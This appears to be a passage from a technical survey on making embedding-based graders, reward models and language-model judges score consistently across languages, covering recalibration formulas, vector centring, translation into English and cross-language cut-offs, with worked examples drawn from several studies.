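For the DAT, a more direct test would translate real participants' word lists and score each list in both languages. These lists would show how the model scores words that people chose for being unrelated, which the 100 nouns cannot show. If scores in both languages have S-DAT's standard deviation of 4.47 and correlate at 0.65, about as closely as S-DAT and the original did, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 3.74. By the formula given earlier, about 110 lists would then give an 80% chance of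 detecting a one-point offset.

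## Recalibrating scores language by language

Once a tester has measured an offset or an unequal slope, the easiest remedy is to transform the scores separately for each language without changing the embedding model. The arithmetic is simple, but finding the right constants for each language is hard.

In this table, s is the raw score. A grader that compares texts in two languages needs separate constants for each language pair.

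| Method | Recalibrated score | Data needed for each language | What becomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correction | s − (language mean − overall mean) | Texts of one quality level | Average score at that level |
| Baseline rescaling | (s − floor) / (1 − floor) | Unrelated pairs | Floor |
| Floor-and-ceiling rescaling | (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor) | Unrelated pairs and pairs with the same meaning | Floor and ceiling |
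| z-scores | (s − mean) / standard deviation | Texts of several quality levels | Mean and spread |
| Percentile matching | Share of calibration scores at or below s | Many texts of several quality levels | Whole distribution |
| Regression | Curve fitted to human ratings | Texts with human ratings | Average rating at each score |

### Baseline rescaling in BERTScore

BERTScore comes with an optional correction. For each language and model, Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences from web text, a million pairs in all, and took their average BERTScore as the baseline b. The rescaled score is

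(x − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, unrelated sentences average 0 and identical ones score 1. In an example from the standard software's documentation, *bert-score* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), an English F1 score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. These numbers imply a baseline of about 0.83, so rescaling makes differences between English scores about six times as large. Users have to switch rescaling on, so two papers could report 0.959 and 0.759 for the same text.

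Zhang and colleagues intended the rescaling only to make scores easier to read. It removes the offset at the floor but sets the ceiling at 1 in every language, and good answers don't reach 1 unless they copy the reference exactly. Suppose the floor is 0.70 in German and 0.80 in Hindi, and equally good answers score 0.91 in German and 0.90 in Hindi. The rescaled scores are 0.70 and 0.50, so rescaling widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.20.

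A baseline is also valid only for the exact setup that produced it. According to the documentation, even a faster version of the same tokenizer gives different scores.

### Rescaling between floor and ceiling

Measuring the ceiling as well avoids the assumption that good answers reach 1. Sun and colleagues rescale the LaBSE cosines of each language pair as

calibrated = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

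and set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. For the ceiling, they use the 90th percentile of the translation cosines instead of the maximum, because a few unusually literal translations would push the maximum up and compress all the other scores. They also keep the ceiling at least 0.10 above the floor, since dividing by a very small range would magnify noise.

The floors reported earlier ran from about 0.16 to 0.38. With an assumed ceiling of 0.95 in both cases, a cosine of 0.60 becomes

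(0.60 − 0.16) / (0.95 − 0.16) = 0.56

in the language pair with the lowest floor, and

(0.60 − 0.38) / (0.95 − 0.38) = 0.39

in the pair with the highest. The same raw cosine is more than halfway up one scale and well under halfway up the other.

Aligning the endpoints does not guarantee that scores in between mean the same thing across languages. The formula is a straight line through two points, but real scores may follow a curve whose shape differs by language. For example, if the xCOMET scores from *XQ-MEval* are rescaled so that translations with five major errors average 0 and those with one error average 1, translations with three errors get 0.46 in German and 0.35 in Japanese. Sun and colleagues therefore treat comparisons of calibrated values between language pairs as descriptive only, and advise against using them to rank languages.

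Within one language pair, calibration keeps the scores in the same order as the cosines, except where it creates ties. With a floor of 0.38, cosines of 0.20 and 0.35 both become 0. Ties had almost no effect on Sun and colleagues' main result, the share of solution pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity but not for step-by-step similarity. Undoing the calibration changed this share by less than 0.0001 in each of three evaluations. When they set the quarters across all 21 language pairs together, the share moved by up to 1.5 percentage points, because calibration can change the order of scores from different pairs.

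The formula is only guaranteed to preserve the order of scores when it is applied to the final score. If one answer has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50, and another has 0.64 for both, their F1 scores are 0.643 and 0.640. Rescaling precision and recall with a baseline of 0.40 before computing F1 changes the scores to 0.28 and 0.40, which reverses their order. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rescaling F1 separately.

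### Z-scores and the correction in XQ-MEval

A z-score measures how far a score lies above or below the language's average, in standard deviations:

z = (score − μ) / σ

*XQ-MEval* estimates each language's mean score (μ) and standard deviation (σ) from artificial translations. It pools the scores of 102 translations at each of six quality levels, from no errors to five, so every language has the same mix of quality levels.

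The next table shows how well the metrics agree with the true order in all nine languages (Kendall's tau), before and after the correction.

| Metric | Systems, raw | Systems, z-scores | Single translations, raw | Single translations, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| COMET-22 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
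| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| COMETKiwi-23 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Recalibration improves all seven metrics, and it helps COMETKiwi-22, which already had the most even scale, the least. The gains are small but statistically significant (p = 0.001 for systems and 0.005 for single translations). These p-values match a test that treats the metrics as independent, but several belong to the same family, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

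The gains in ranking systems come entirely from dividing by σ. Every system covers the same languages, so subtracting μ lowers all their averages by the same amount and cannot change their order. Dividing by σ gives less weight to languages in which each error lowers the score more. Both steps matter for single translations pooled across languages.

This test favours the correction because the constants come from the same collection of translations as the test systems. The researchers therefore also applied their constants to real translations from English into German and Spanish with human MQM ratings. The correlation between COMETKiwi-23's ranking of the systems and the human ranking rose from 45.05% to 46.81%. The gain is encouraging because the constants came from artificial errors, but it is small, and the evidence covers only one metric and two European languages. Spanish translations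 with several errors were rare, so the researchers also left out German translations with many errors.

### The averaging example after correction

In the earlier xCOMET example, system A made one major error per sentence in German and three in Japanese, and system B did the reverse. B led by 6.3 points although both made the same total number of errors. Converting the scores to z-scores reduces this lead. Each language's z-scores use the mean and standard deviation of its five average scores, one for each error count from one to five.

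| | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five averages | 73.88 | 53.05 |
| Standard deviation | 12.58 | 17.50 |
| z-score with one error | 1.431 | 1.588 |
| z-score with three errors | −0.084 | −0.220 |

System A now averages (1.431 − 0.220)/2 = 0.606 and system B averages (−0.084 + 1.588)/2 = 0.752. One standard deviation averages about 15 points across the two languages, so the gap of about 0.15 standard deviations equals about 2.2 points, roughly a third of the original gap.

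This calculation simplifies the published method, which uses the scores of individual translations and includes error-free ones. The published method's σ therefore also reflects differences between translations with the same number of errors.

The rest of the gap remains because the Japanese scores fall less evenly than the German ones. Each additional error lowers the German average by 8 to 10 points, but the second error lowers the Japanese average by 17 points and the fifth by only 6. A linear formula cannot make these two patterns match.

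The correction works better for COMET-22 because its scores fall almost evenly in both languages. System A's raw lead of 2.1 points shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations, about an eighth of its former size. Plotting each language's scores against quality before choosing a formula shows whether a straight line is good enough.

### Matching percentiles

Percentile matching can handle curves, because it replaces each score with its rank among calibration scores in the same language:

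percentile(s) = number of calibration scores at or below s / number of calibration scores

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, compared this method with a mean correction. They trained a language model by having it answer each question in several languages and rewarding answers whose vectors were close to a reference answer's. Raw similarities would also reward the model for choosing a language pair that scores high.

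For each language pair, they collected 30 reference answers with translations. They added ten randomly chosen wrong answers for each reference, plus the two wrong answers most similar to it. The percentile method uses all of these scores. The mean correction uses only the translations:

corrected = s − λ × (pair mean − overall mean)

The constant λ sets how much of the difference to remove.

The paper illustrates both methods with Korean and Chinese answers to two Korean questions.

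| Answer | Raw | Mean-corrected | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summary, Korean | 0.937 | 0.905 | 0.054 |
| Book summary, Chinese | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.056 |
| Website themes, Korean | 0.987 | 0.955 | 0.549 |
| Website themes, Chinese | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.560 |

Both methods move the Chinese answer ahead of the Korean one each time. This looks right for the website question, because the Chinese answer mentions the responsive design that the reference describes and the Korean one does not. For the book, the Korean summary seems to cover more of the reference's topics, so the correction may be too large.

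The percentiles also show how narrow the raw scale is. Even a cosine of 0.937 is lower than about 95% of the calibration scores, and most of those higher scores come from wrong answers. A percentile depends on the mix of good and bad calibration texts, so every language needs the same proportions of each.

On five benchmarks, the trained model averaged 32.15 with the mean correction and 31.92 with percentiles, compared with 28.64 before training. The percentile method, though more flexible, brought no benefit here. The comparison does not include a run with raw similarities, so how much either correction contributed is unknown.

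Developers who filter web text often use percentiles as cut-offs. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) scores documents with an embedding-based quality classifier and keeps the top 10% in each language. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) keeps a document only if three such classifiers all place it above their 60th (or 70th) percentile.

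Cutoffs set separately for each language are relative standards. Suppose 40% of the German documents and 10% of the Hindi ones are good. Even with a perfect classifier, keeping the top 20% in each language would discard half of the good German documents, while half of the Hindi documents kept would be poor. This can be acceptable for training data, where developers want the best text available in every language, but it would be unfair in an exam with a fixed standard.

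Requiring documents to pass several classifiers adds another inequality between languages. With each cut-off at the 60th percentile, three classifiers that agree perfectly keep 40% of the documents, but three with independent scores keep only 0.4³ = 6.4%. If the classifiers agree less in Hindi than in German, they keep a smaller share of the Hindi documents, even though the percentile cut-offs are the same in both languages.

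### Regression on human ratings

Regression converts a score into the rating that people would give on average. Tacheny fits three kinds of curve to 5,749 rated pairs of English sentences, choosing the constants that minimise the squared difference between prediction and rating. The simplest is an S-shaped curve with two constants:

rating = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Beta calibration adds a third constant, so that the curve can rise at different rates near the top and bottom. With u = (s + 1)/2, its formula is

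rating = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a × ln u − b × ln(1 − u)))

The third method, isotonic regression, fits steps of any height that never go down.

Tacheny tried to make six English embedding models comparable. With a raw cut-off of 0.8, between 29.0% and 73.4% of the accepted pairs were truly similar, depending on the model. After calibration, the range was 78.9% to 85.9%. The choice of calibration curve mattered only for the highest scores, where the S-shaped curve never reached 0.9 on the test pairs and isotonic regression produced ties.

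The results do not carry over directly from models to languages. All six models scored the same sentences and were measured against the same people's ratings. Calibrations for German and Japanese would normally use different raters. If the German raters are stricter, regression will build their strictness into the German scores, and the two scales will look comparable when they are not.

One solution is to translate a set of rated pairs and keep the original ratings, if the translations preserve the meaning. Sabolčec and colleagues used a similar idea to train their classifier. They translated about five million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from the embeddings of the original texts. All languages share one standard, although it includes the English classifiers'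 biases and any translation errors. The researchers still select a fixed share of documents in each language, so their results do not show whether one absolute cut-off would work.

Tacheny also found that the calibrated values did not transfer to two datasets with different rating instructions. They were too low on both datasets for every model, and for three of the six models they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. A curve fitted to ratings of "similarity" may therefore be wrong for a teacher who grades correctness.

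### How recalibration can erase real differences

The biggest risk is calibrating on real answers or translations whose quality differs between languages. Suppose a grader scores three German and three Japanese translations, and each score equals the translation's true quality.

| | Quality and raw score | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 70, 80, 90 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Japanese | 50, 60, 70 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

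The German translations are 20 points better on average, but after recalibration the two sets look identical. A German translation of quality 70 now scores −1.22 and a Japanese one of the same quality scores 1.22, though there was no offset between them before.

The remedy is to estimate each language's constants from calibration texts that match in quality across languages. If the texts in each language have qualities of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, both sets have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 14.1. The German translations then average 0.71 and the Japanese ones −0.71, which preserves the real difference in quality between them.

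Collections of real outputs rarely meet this condition. In the WMT data described earlier, average human ratings differed widely between translation directions, probably mainly because the systems differed in quality. Z-scores computed from those translations would make the worst direction look as good as the best. Percentiles would also erase differences in spread, such as when one class has more excellent and more very weak students than another.

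Measuring the floor on unrelated texts is safer, because those texts don't have to be good. But the floor can also reflect real similarity in content. If Chinese debaters used the same general arguments whatever the motion, subtracting a floor measured on unrelated Chinese debates would hide some of their repetitiveness.

Lai's results show that the choice of correction can change which language looks more repetitive. With multilingual-E5-large, the Chinese debates looked slightly less repetitive than the English ones after the floor was subtracted, but 1.50 standard deviations more repetitive in z-scores. The z-scored gap was also positive with the other two models, at 0.52 and 0.39. The two corrections can disagree when the languages' scores have different spreads. For example, an English score 0.10 above its floor with a spread of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 2, while a Chinese score 0.09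 above its floor with a spread of 0.03 becomes 3. Lai treats these variants as checks on how sensitive the result is to each model's scale.

### Small samples

Calibration constants are estimates, and a correction adds their error to every score in the language. If calibration scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 30 texts has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × 0.05 / √30 = 0.018

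When each language has a separate sample of 30 texts, the difference between their average scores has a margin of error of about 0.025. Correcting an offset of 0.01 estimated this way could easily make the scores less comparable. Using the same 30 texts in both languages reduces this error, because hard texts tend to lower both averages.

Spreads are even harder to estimate. With 30 texts and a normal distribution, the standard deviation has a margin of error of about 26%, which causes a similar error in the slope. The 90th percentile depends mostly on the three or four highest scores. A mean correction is therefore better for small samples, perhaps with a λ below 1 to remove only part of the estimated offset.

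Graders that compare text across languages also need quickly growing numbers of samples as languages are added, because each pairing of languages needs its own set of constants. The 14 languages in Guo and colleagues' training data would need 105 sets, 91 for pairs of different languages and 14 for comparisons within a language.

Human labels are even scarcer. Lai's 200 labelled pairs of arguments were too few to estimate the relationship between score and repetition separately for English and Chinese. The paper therefore fits one curve to both languages, which assumes that the same score means the same thing in each.

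### Changes of subject and mixed languages

A floor and ceiling measured on one subject may be wrong for another. LaBSE floors, for example, were higher for scientific solutions. If a teacher uses a floor of 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.95 for physics answers whose true floor is 0.30, an unrelated answer scores 0.18 instead of 0. The best calibration texts are answers of similar length to similar questions.

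Recalibration also requires knowing the language of each text. In the worked example, applying the wrong constants to a cosine of 0.60 would change the result from 0.56 to 0.39. Automatic language detection is least reliable for short answers, closely related languages and unusual spellings such as Hindi in Latin letters. Guo and colleagues reward an answer only if the detector finds the requested language, which prevents the model from exploiting another language's constants.

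An answer that is half German and half English has no obvious set of constants. Averaging the two sets would be a guess, since the floor for mixed texts may not lie between the German and English floors. A school that expects such answers should build a separate calibration set of mixed texts or have people grade them.

### Poor validity

No increasing function can fix a grader that ranks answers in the wrong order. If a wrong Hindi answer has a higher cosine than a correct one, it will still score at least as high after any of these corrections. Tacheny's English models ranked two sentence pairs differently in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, so calibration could not make their scores identical.

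Unequal validity also makes a shared cut-off unfair. Suppose scores correlate with true quality at 0.8 in German but only 0.4 in Hindi. Suppose also that quality follows the same normal distribution in both languages, and that the 16% of answers more than one standard deviation above average deserve to pass.

| Correction | German answers that pass | Hindi answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| z-scores | 16%, of which 62% deserve it | 16%, of which 34% deserve it |
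| Regression on ratings | 11% | 0.6% |

Z-scores equalize the pass rates, but the Hindi decisions are much less accurate. Regression moves the predicted ratings towards the average when the score contains little information, so hardly any Hindi answers reach the cut-off. Only a more accurate grader would solve the problem.

### Rankings, averages and cut-offs

Recalibration is unnecessary for ranking answers within one language, because all of these methods preserve the order apart from ties. It is useful when answers in several languages are ranked together, for example for a scholarship. Both the mean and the slope then need correcting, and a few wrong constants can move all of a language's answers up or down the list.

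When all systems cover the same languages, only unequal slopes need correcting before scores are averaged over languages. If one system was tested in German and Hindi and another in German and Japanese, the offsets need correcting too. A linear correction is not enough when scores follow differently shaped curves, as with xCOMET. Zouhar and colleagues suggest counting wins in each language instead, which avoids the problem.

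For cut-offs, recalibrating the scores is equivalent to setting a different raw cut-off for each language:

raw cut-off = floor + t × (ceiling − floor)

Here t is the cut-off on the shared scale. With t = 0.5 and the values from the worked example, the raw cut-off is 0.555 at a floor of 0.16 and 0.665 at a floor of 0.38. The scores can stay as they are, which makes the decision easier to explain to students.

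Matching the floor and ceiling or the mean and spread across languages does not prove that the cut-offs are fair. A more direct check is to score new texts of known quality in every language, some just above the intended standard and some just below it, and compare the pass rates. If 60% of borderline German answers pass but only 30% of equally good Hindi ones do, the cut-offs need adjusting around that point, regardless of how the scores compare elsewhere on the scale.

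## Changing the vectors, translating into English or using a language model as judge

Recalibration adjusts a grader's output. A tester can also make changes earlier, by editing the vectors before computing cosines or by translating every answer into English. The tester can also replace the embedding-based grader with a language model that reads the answer and returns a score.

### Subtracting a language's average vector

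Centring means averaging the vectors of a large, varied sample of texts in one language, then subtracting that average from every vector in the language. If each vector is the sum of a meaning part and a part shared by all texts in the language, the meaning parts roughly cancel out in the average, so the average is close to the shared part.

The table shows four texts in two dimensions. The meaning parts are the same in both languages, but the shared part is (1, 1) in German and (2, 2) in Hindi.

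| Text | Meaning part | German vector | Hindi vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| C | (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| D | (0, −2) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Texts A and B are unrelated, since their meaning parts have a cosine of 0. Yet their full vectors have a cosine of 6/10 = 0.60 in German and 16/20 = 0.80 in Hindi. The four German vectors average (1, 1), and the four Hindi vectors average (2, 2). Subtracting each language's average from its vectors leaves only the meaning parts, so both cosines drop to 0.

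Unlike score recalibration, centring can change the order of answers within a language. Text D is also unrelated to A, but their raw German cosine is 0.45, so B looks closer to A than D does. After centring, the cosines of B and D with A are both 0. The change improves the order here, but centring can also make it worse, so the grader's validity needs to be tested again afterwards.

*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) applied centring to multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two gap-filling models without contrastive training. Libovický and colleagues estimated each language's average from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then searched for each test sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, in 30 combinations of six languages. Centring raised the share of correct matches from 77.6% to 83.8% for multilingual BERT and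 from 88.3% to 92.3% for XLM-R.

But centring removed only part of the language information. A simple classifier could still tell which of 73 languages a centred multilingual BERT vector came from in 85.3% of cases, down from 96.0% before centring. Using parallel texts to fit a linear map into the English part of the space helped more. With at most 3,000 translated sentences per language pair, the matching accuracy reached 98.3% and 99.6%.

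Better matching did not make the cosine a useful measure of quality. The same researchers compared English sentences with their German machine translations, and checked the cosines against the amount of correction each translation needed. After centring, the correlation was 0.005 for multilingual BERT and 0.001 for XLM-R, and the linear map raised it only to 0.163 and 0.190. A grader has to tell a good translation from a slightly wrong one, which is much harder than finding a translation among thousands of unrelated sentences.

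### Removing directions that encode language

Another approach removes everything in a vector that points in a chosen direction. If c is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v · c) c

In the example, the shared parts point along c = (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction turns the German vector for A from (3, 1) into (1, −1) and leaves D at (1, −1). The two unrelated texts now have a cosine of 1, because part of their meaning also lay along c. The damage is extreme here because only one dimension remains. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but they can also lose meaning if the removed direction carries it.

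In *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) computed each language's main directions from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They tested the method on questions that each had one correct answer in each of 11 languages. The table gives the mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top of the search results. The four models differ only in how their developers trained them to match questions with answers.

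| Training data | Original | One direction removed | Four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.8 | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| Question and answer in the same language, mixed batches | 23.3 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| Question and answer in the same language, one language per batch | 50.8 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| Question and answer often in different languages | 62.6 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

Removing one direction nearly doubled the score of the model with the strongest preference for its own language, but it lowered the score of the model that already aligned languages well. Yang and colleagues suspect that the main directions of the better model also carry meaning.

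The table also supports the earlier argument about the mix of languages in a training batch. Keeping each batch in one language raised the score from 23.3 to 50.8, which is more than any edit to the finished vectors achieved. Changing the training is therefore the better remedy for a developer who can retrain the model.

Two papers find the directions in other ways. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) uses classifiers to identify a vector's language, removes the directions they rely on, and repeats this until a linear classifier can no longer identify the language. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) looks for a small set of directions that carries the language information for all languages. The paper notes that it is unclear exactly which signals earlier methods remove. Unlike centring, a single set of directions lets the grader apply the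 same edit to every answer without knowing its language.

### Switching off individual units

More selective editing can work better. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of multilingual-E5-large. This network represents each vector as a few active units from a much larger set, then rebuilds the vector from them. Before rebuilding, they switched off every unit that was active in at least 99.9% of the texts in the vector's language, or in at least that share of the texts in each of two or more languages.

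One test of the edited vectors used a search task with 488 passages in ten languages. Each question had ten correct results, one per language. The original model strongly favoured the language of the question. For Chinese questions, its top 20 results contained on average 17.0 wrong passages in Chinese and 2.6 of the ten correct ones. With the edited vectors, the top 20 contained 5.3 wrong Chinese passages and 6.8 correct ones.

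The next table gives the ranking quality (nDCG, which reaches 1 if all correct passages come first).

| Vectors | Average of ten languages | Chinese questions | Russian questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.340 | 0.274 |
| Main directions of all texts removed | 0.539 | 0.418 | 0.263 |
| Rewritten, nothing switched off | 0.541 | 0.346 | 0.275 |
| Rewritten, language units switched off | 0.653 | 0.695 | 0.277 |

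Rewriting alone does almost nothing (third row), so the gain comes from switching off the units. But some of these units are common to several languages, so the gain may not come entirely from removing language identity. The method helped Russian on a second task (0.797 to 0.896) but left it almost unchanged on this one, so an edit can reduce the bias on average and still leave one language far behind.

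These results are promising for a school that compares answers in several languages with one English reference. They are much less informative about a grader that compares Hindi answers with a Hindi reference and German answers with a German one, because Kim and colleagues did not check whether equally good answers get equal scores within each language.

### A bias that languages mostly share

Subtracting one average vector from all text embeddings would be simpler than estimating one per language. Ren, Sun and Liang tested this on 38 embedding models and a large multilingual collection of tasks in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2026). They estimated each model's average from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences, then either subtracted it from each embedding or removed the embedding's component along it.

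Removing the direction clearly improved classification in 29 models and clearly harmed it in none. The gains were small, at most 0.69 percentage points across all tasks in a closer study of five models. The researchers had also deliberately added models with long average vectors after noticing that these benefited most. Whitening, a more drastic correction that also rescales the vectors to vary equally in every direction, made all five models worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

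To see whether the average depends on language, Ren and colleagues recomputed it for one model, multilingual-E5-large-instruct, using 10,000 sentences from each of ten Wikipedia editions. The English average and the ten-language average had a cosine similarity of 0.973, an angle of about 13 degrees, and nearly the same length (0.849 and 0.843). This suggests that most of the bias comes from the model rather than from any one language. However, the two averages are not independent, because English is one of the ten languages. The researchers also did not repeat the benchmark tasks with the ten-language average.

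A mostly shared bias is not a reason to correct every language with the English average, because offsets come from the part that languages do not share. The published figures allow a rough calculation. For vectors of length 1, the floor is about the squared length of the average vector. This gives 0.72 for English and 0.71 for the other nine languages taken together, so there is almost no offset at the floor. But the average of the nine languages lies about 0.22 away from the English one. Subtracting the English average from texts in these languages leaves vectors with a typical length of about 0.58, and the texts still share a part of length 0.22. Their new floor is therefore about

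(0.22 / 0.58)² = 0.14

while the English floor drops to about 0. The correction would lower both floors but create an offset of 0.14 between them. Benchmark gains would not reveal this, since classification accuracy does not depend on languages having the same floor.

Separate averages avoid this problem if the samples cover similar subjects. If the Hindi sample consists of news and the German one of encyclopedia articles, centring the Hindi vectors also removes what is typical of news. Estimating the average from the students' own answers is worse. If most answers to a question are correct, their average contains the content of the correct answer, and subtracting it removes what the grader should reward.

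The average also has to come from texts in the same format as the answers. Some embedding models take a short instruction before the text. When Ren and colleagues added a classification instruction, the English average turned by 30 degrees, more than twice the angle between the English and multilingual averages.

### Translating everything into English

Translating all answers and references into English means the embedding model receives only English text. Differences between the model's German and Hindi scales then no longer matter, and one set of calibration constants may be enough. However, any error or tendency of the translator also affects the score.

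In *Uncovering interactive effects of affective voice tone and personality diversity*, sixty pairs of Japanese speakers took the Divergent Association Task, the word-naming test of creativity, with each pair agreeing on ten nouns. The researchers translated the nouns into English and scored them with GloVe, dropping any that were missing from its vocabulary. The scores averaged 79.5 with a standard deviation of 4.6, which the researchers describe as closely matching the original study.

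This similarity is weak evidence that the two scales match, because the tasks were different. The Japanese participants worked in pairs for 15 minutes, while the original task gives one person four minutes. If working together for longer improves the lists, the averages could be similar even if an offset lowers the Japanese scores. The researchers did not score the Japanese nouns directly, so the study does not show how much translation changed the results.

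Single words are also hard to translate for this purpose. The Japanese noun 湯 means "hot water", and a model with one vector per word has no entry for the phrase. 足 can mean "foot" or "leg", and the translator's choice changes the distance to every other word on the list.

Translating a text can change its score a lot, as it did for the German creative responses in Saretzki and colleagues' study. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments, flags about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. The tool may be too strict in German, but translation may also soften insults, and the ratio alone can't separate the two explanations.

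Lai's study of debates is more favourable, since translation into English removed most of the gap between the Chinese and English debates with BGE-M3. But Lai used back-translated English debates as a control, and a school that translates Hindi answers but not English ones lacks this control.

Translation can also hide differences in quality. A translation program often turns a misspelled or clumsy German sentence into fluent English, while an English-speaking student's mistakes remain. This may be acceptable in a biology test, where only the content counts, but not in a test of writing. The program may also resolve an ambiguity in the student's favour. The German word "sie", for example, can mean "she", "it" or "they". The program has to choose one, so the English answer may be clearer than the original.

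Unequal translation quality creates a new offset between languages. Suppose the translator damages 2% of German answers and 10% of Hindi ones, and each damaged answer loses 0.15 points of similarity. The average loss is then 0.003 in German and 0.015 in Hindi. The difference of 0.012 is small compared with many offsets reported earlier, but correcting the Hindi average can't repair the damage, because it raises every Hindi score equally when only one answer in ten lost points.

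### Language models as judges

A language model can grade an answer directly if the prompt contains the question, the answer and a scale. Reward models are a related kind of grader, which developers use to train chatbots. They add a layer to a language model that outputs a single number for the quality of a response. Many learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the formula

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

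If both responses are in Hindi, adding five points to every Hindi score leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Like the contrastive loss described earlier, this kind of training therefore does little to keep languages on one scale.

Zhou and colleagues measured the result with professionally translated prompts and responses in 23 languages. Four language models (Aya Expanse, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and M-Prometheus) rated the responses from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them on their own scales. The table gives the averages for seven languages.

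| Language | Language-model judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' averages differ by up to 0.51 points for the same content. Languages with less web text tend to get higher scores, especially from the reward models, where the rank correlation between average score and amount of web text is −0.81. Indonesian is an exception, because it has less web text than German but gets a lower reward score.

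Part of the judges' shift may come from the instructions, because Zhou and colleagues also translated the grading prompt into each language. The word for "good" may be stronger in one translation than in another. The reward models received no grading instructions, so translated instructions cannot explain their results.

Two newer judges showed the same pattern. On two kinds of task, average scores for the 23 languages differed by up to 0.63 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 with Qwen3-32B. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures may not apply to current judges.

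### One cut-off for 23 languages

The usual accuracy test misses these shifts because it only checks whether a grader scores the better of two responses higher. On safety questions, one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA, ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With one cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A weak response to a loaded question about free speech failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with 3.57, although the model scored the better response higher in both languages.

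Zhou and colleagues set each cut-off at the median score and compared the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. For the reward models, the gap between those rates averaged 33.4 percentage points across four kinds of task and reached 43.0 on difficult chat questions.

The researchers then applied a mean correction for each language, and the gap shrank to 11.6 points on average. The mean reduction over the 16 combinations of model and task was 60.9%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers estimated the corrections from the same responses they corrected. Separate corrections or cut-offs for each language also depend on identifying the language of each text correctly.

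Unequal spreads in the scores explain part of the remaining gap. After the correction, scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is five points above the average, 20% of English responses pass but only 14% of Persian ones. Converting the scores to z-scores would remove this difference.

No formula of this kind can remove the interaction between language and item, where individual responses score unusually high or low in particular languages. This interaction accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores on average, ranging from 10.8% to 25.3% depending on the reward model. The other 81.2%, on average, came from some responses scoring higher than others in all languages. Some of the interaction may reflect differences between the translations rather than model errors.

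Chance also contributes to the remaining gap. Each language had about 100 responses for each kind of task, and the highest and lowest of 23 measured rates would differ somewhat even if the true rates were equal.

### Why languages with less text score higher

Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by the total surprisal of each response, which is high when the text is hard for a language model to predict. Languages with higher average surprisal did get higher reward scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But uncertainty about individual responses can't be the whole explanation, because within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to chat responses with higher surprisal.

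Another possible explanation is that the researchers used only the weaker response from each pair for these comparisons. A grader that understands Hindi less well may miss some of a weak response's faults and score it closer to the average. It could also miss some of a good response's strengths and score it too low. The smaller spread of scores in Hindi and Persian fits this explanation but does not prove it.

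Subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores in one language can make some scores less comparable if the gap between languages varies with response quality. Suppose a judge gives a weak response 2.0 in English and 2.5 in Hindi, and a good response 4.5 in English and 4.2 in Hindi. If we test only weak responses, Hindi scores appear to be 0.5 too high. Subtracting 0.5 fixes the weak response but lowers the good one to 3.7, which widens its gap with English from 0.3 to 0.8. Testing only weak responses is the same mistake as testing a translation metric only on good translations, and it could make a judge harsher on the best students writing in Hindi.

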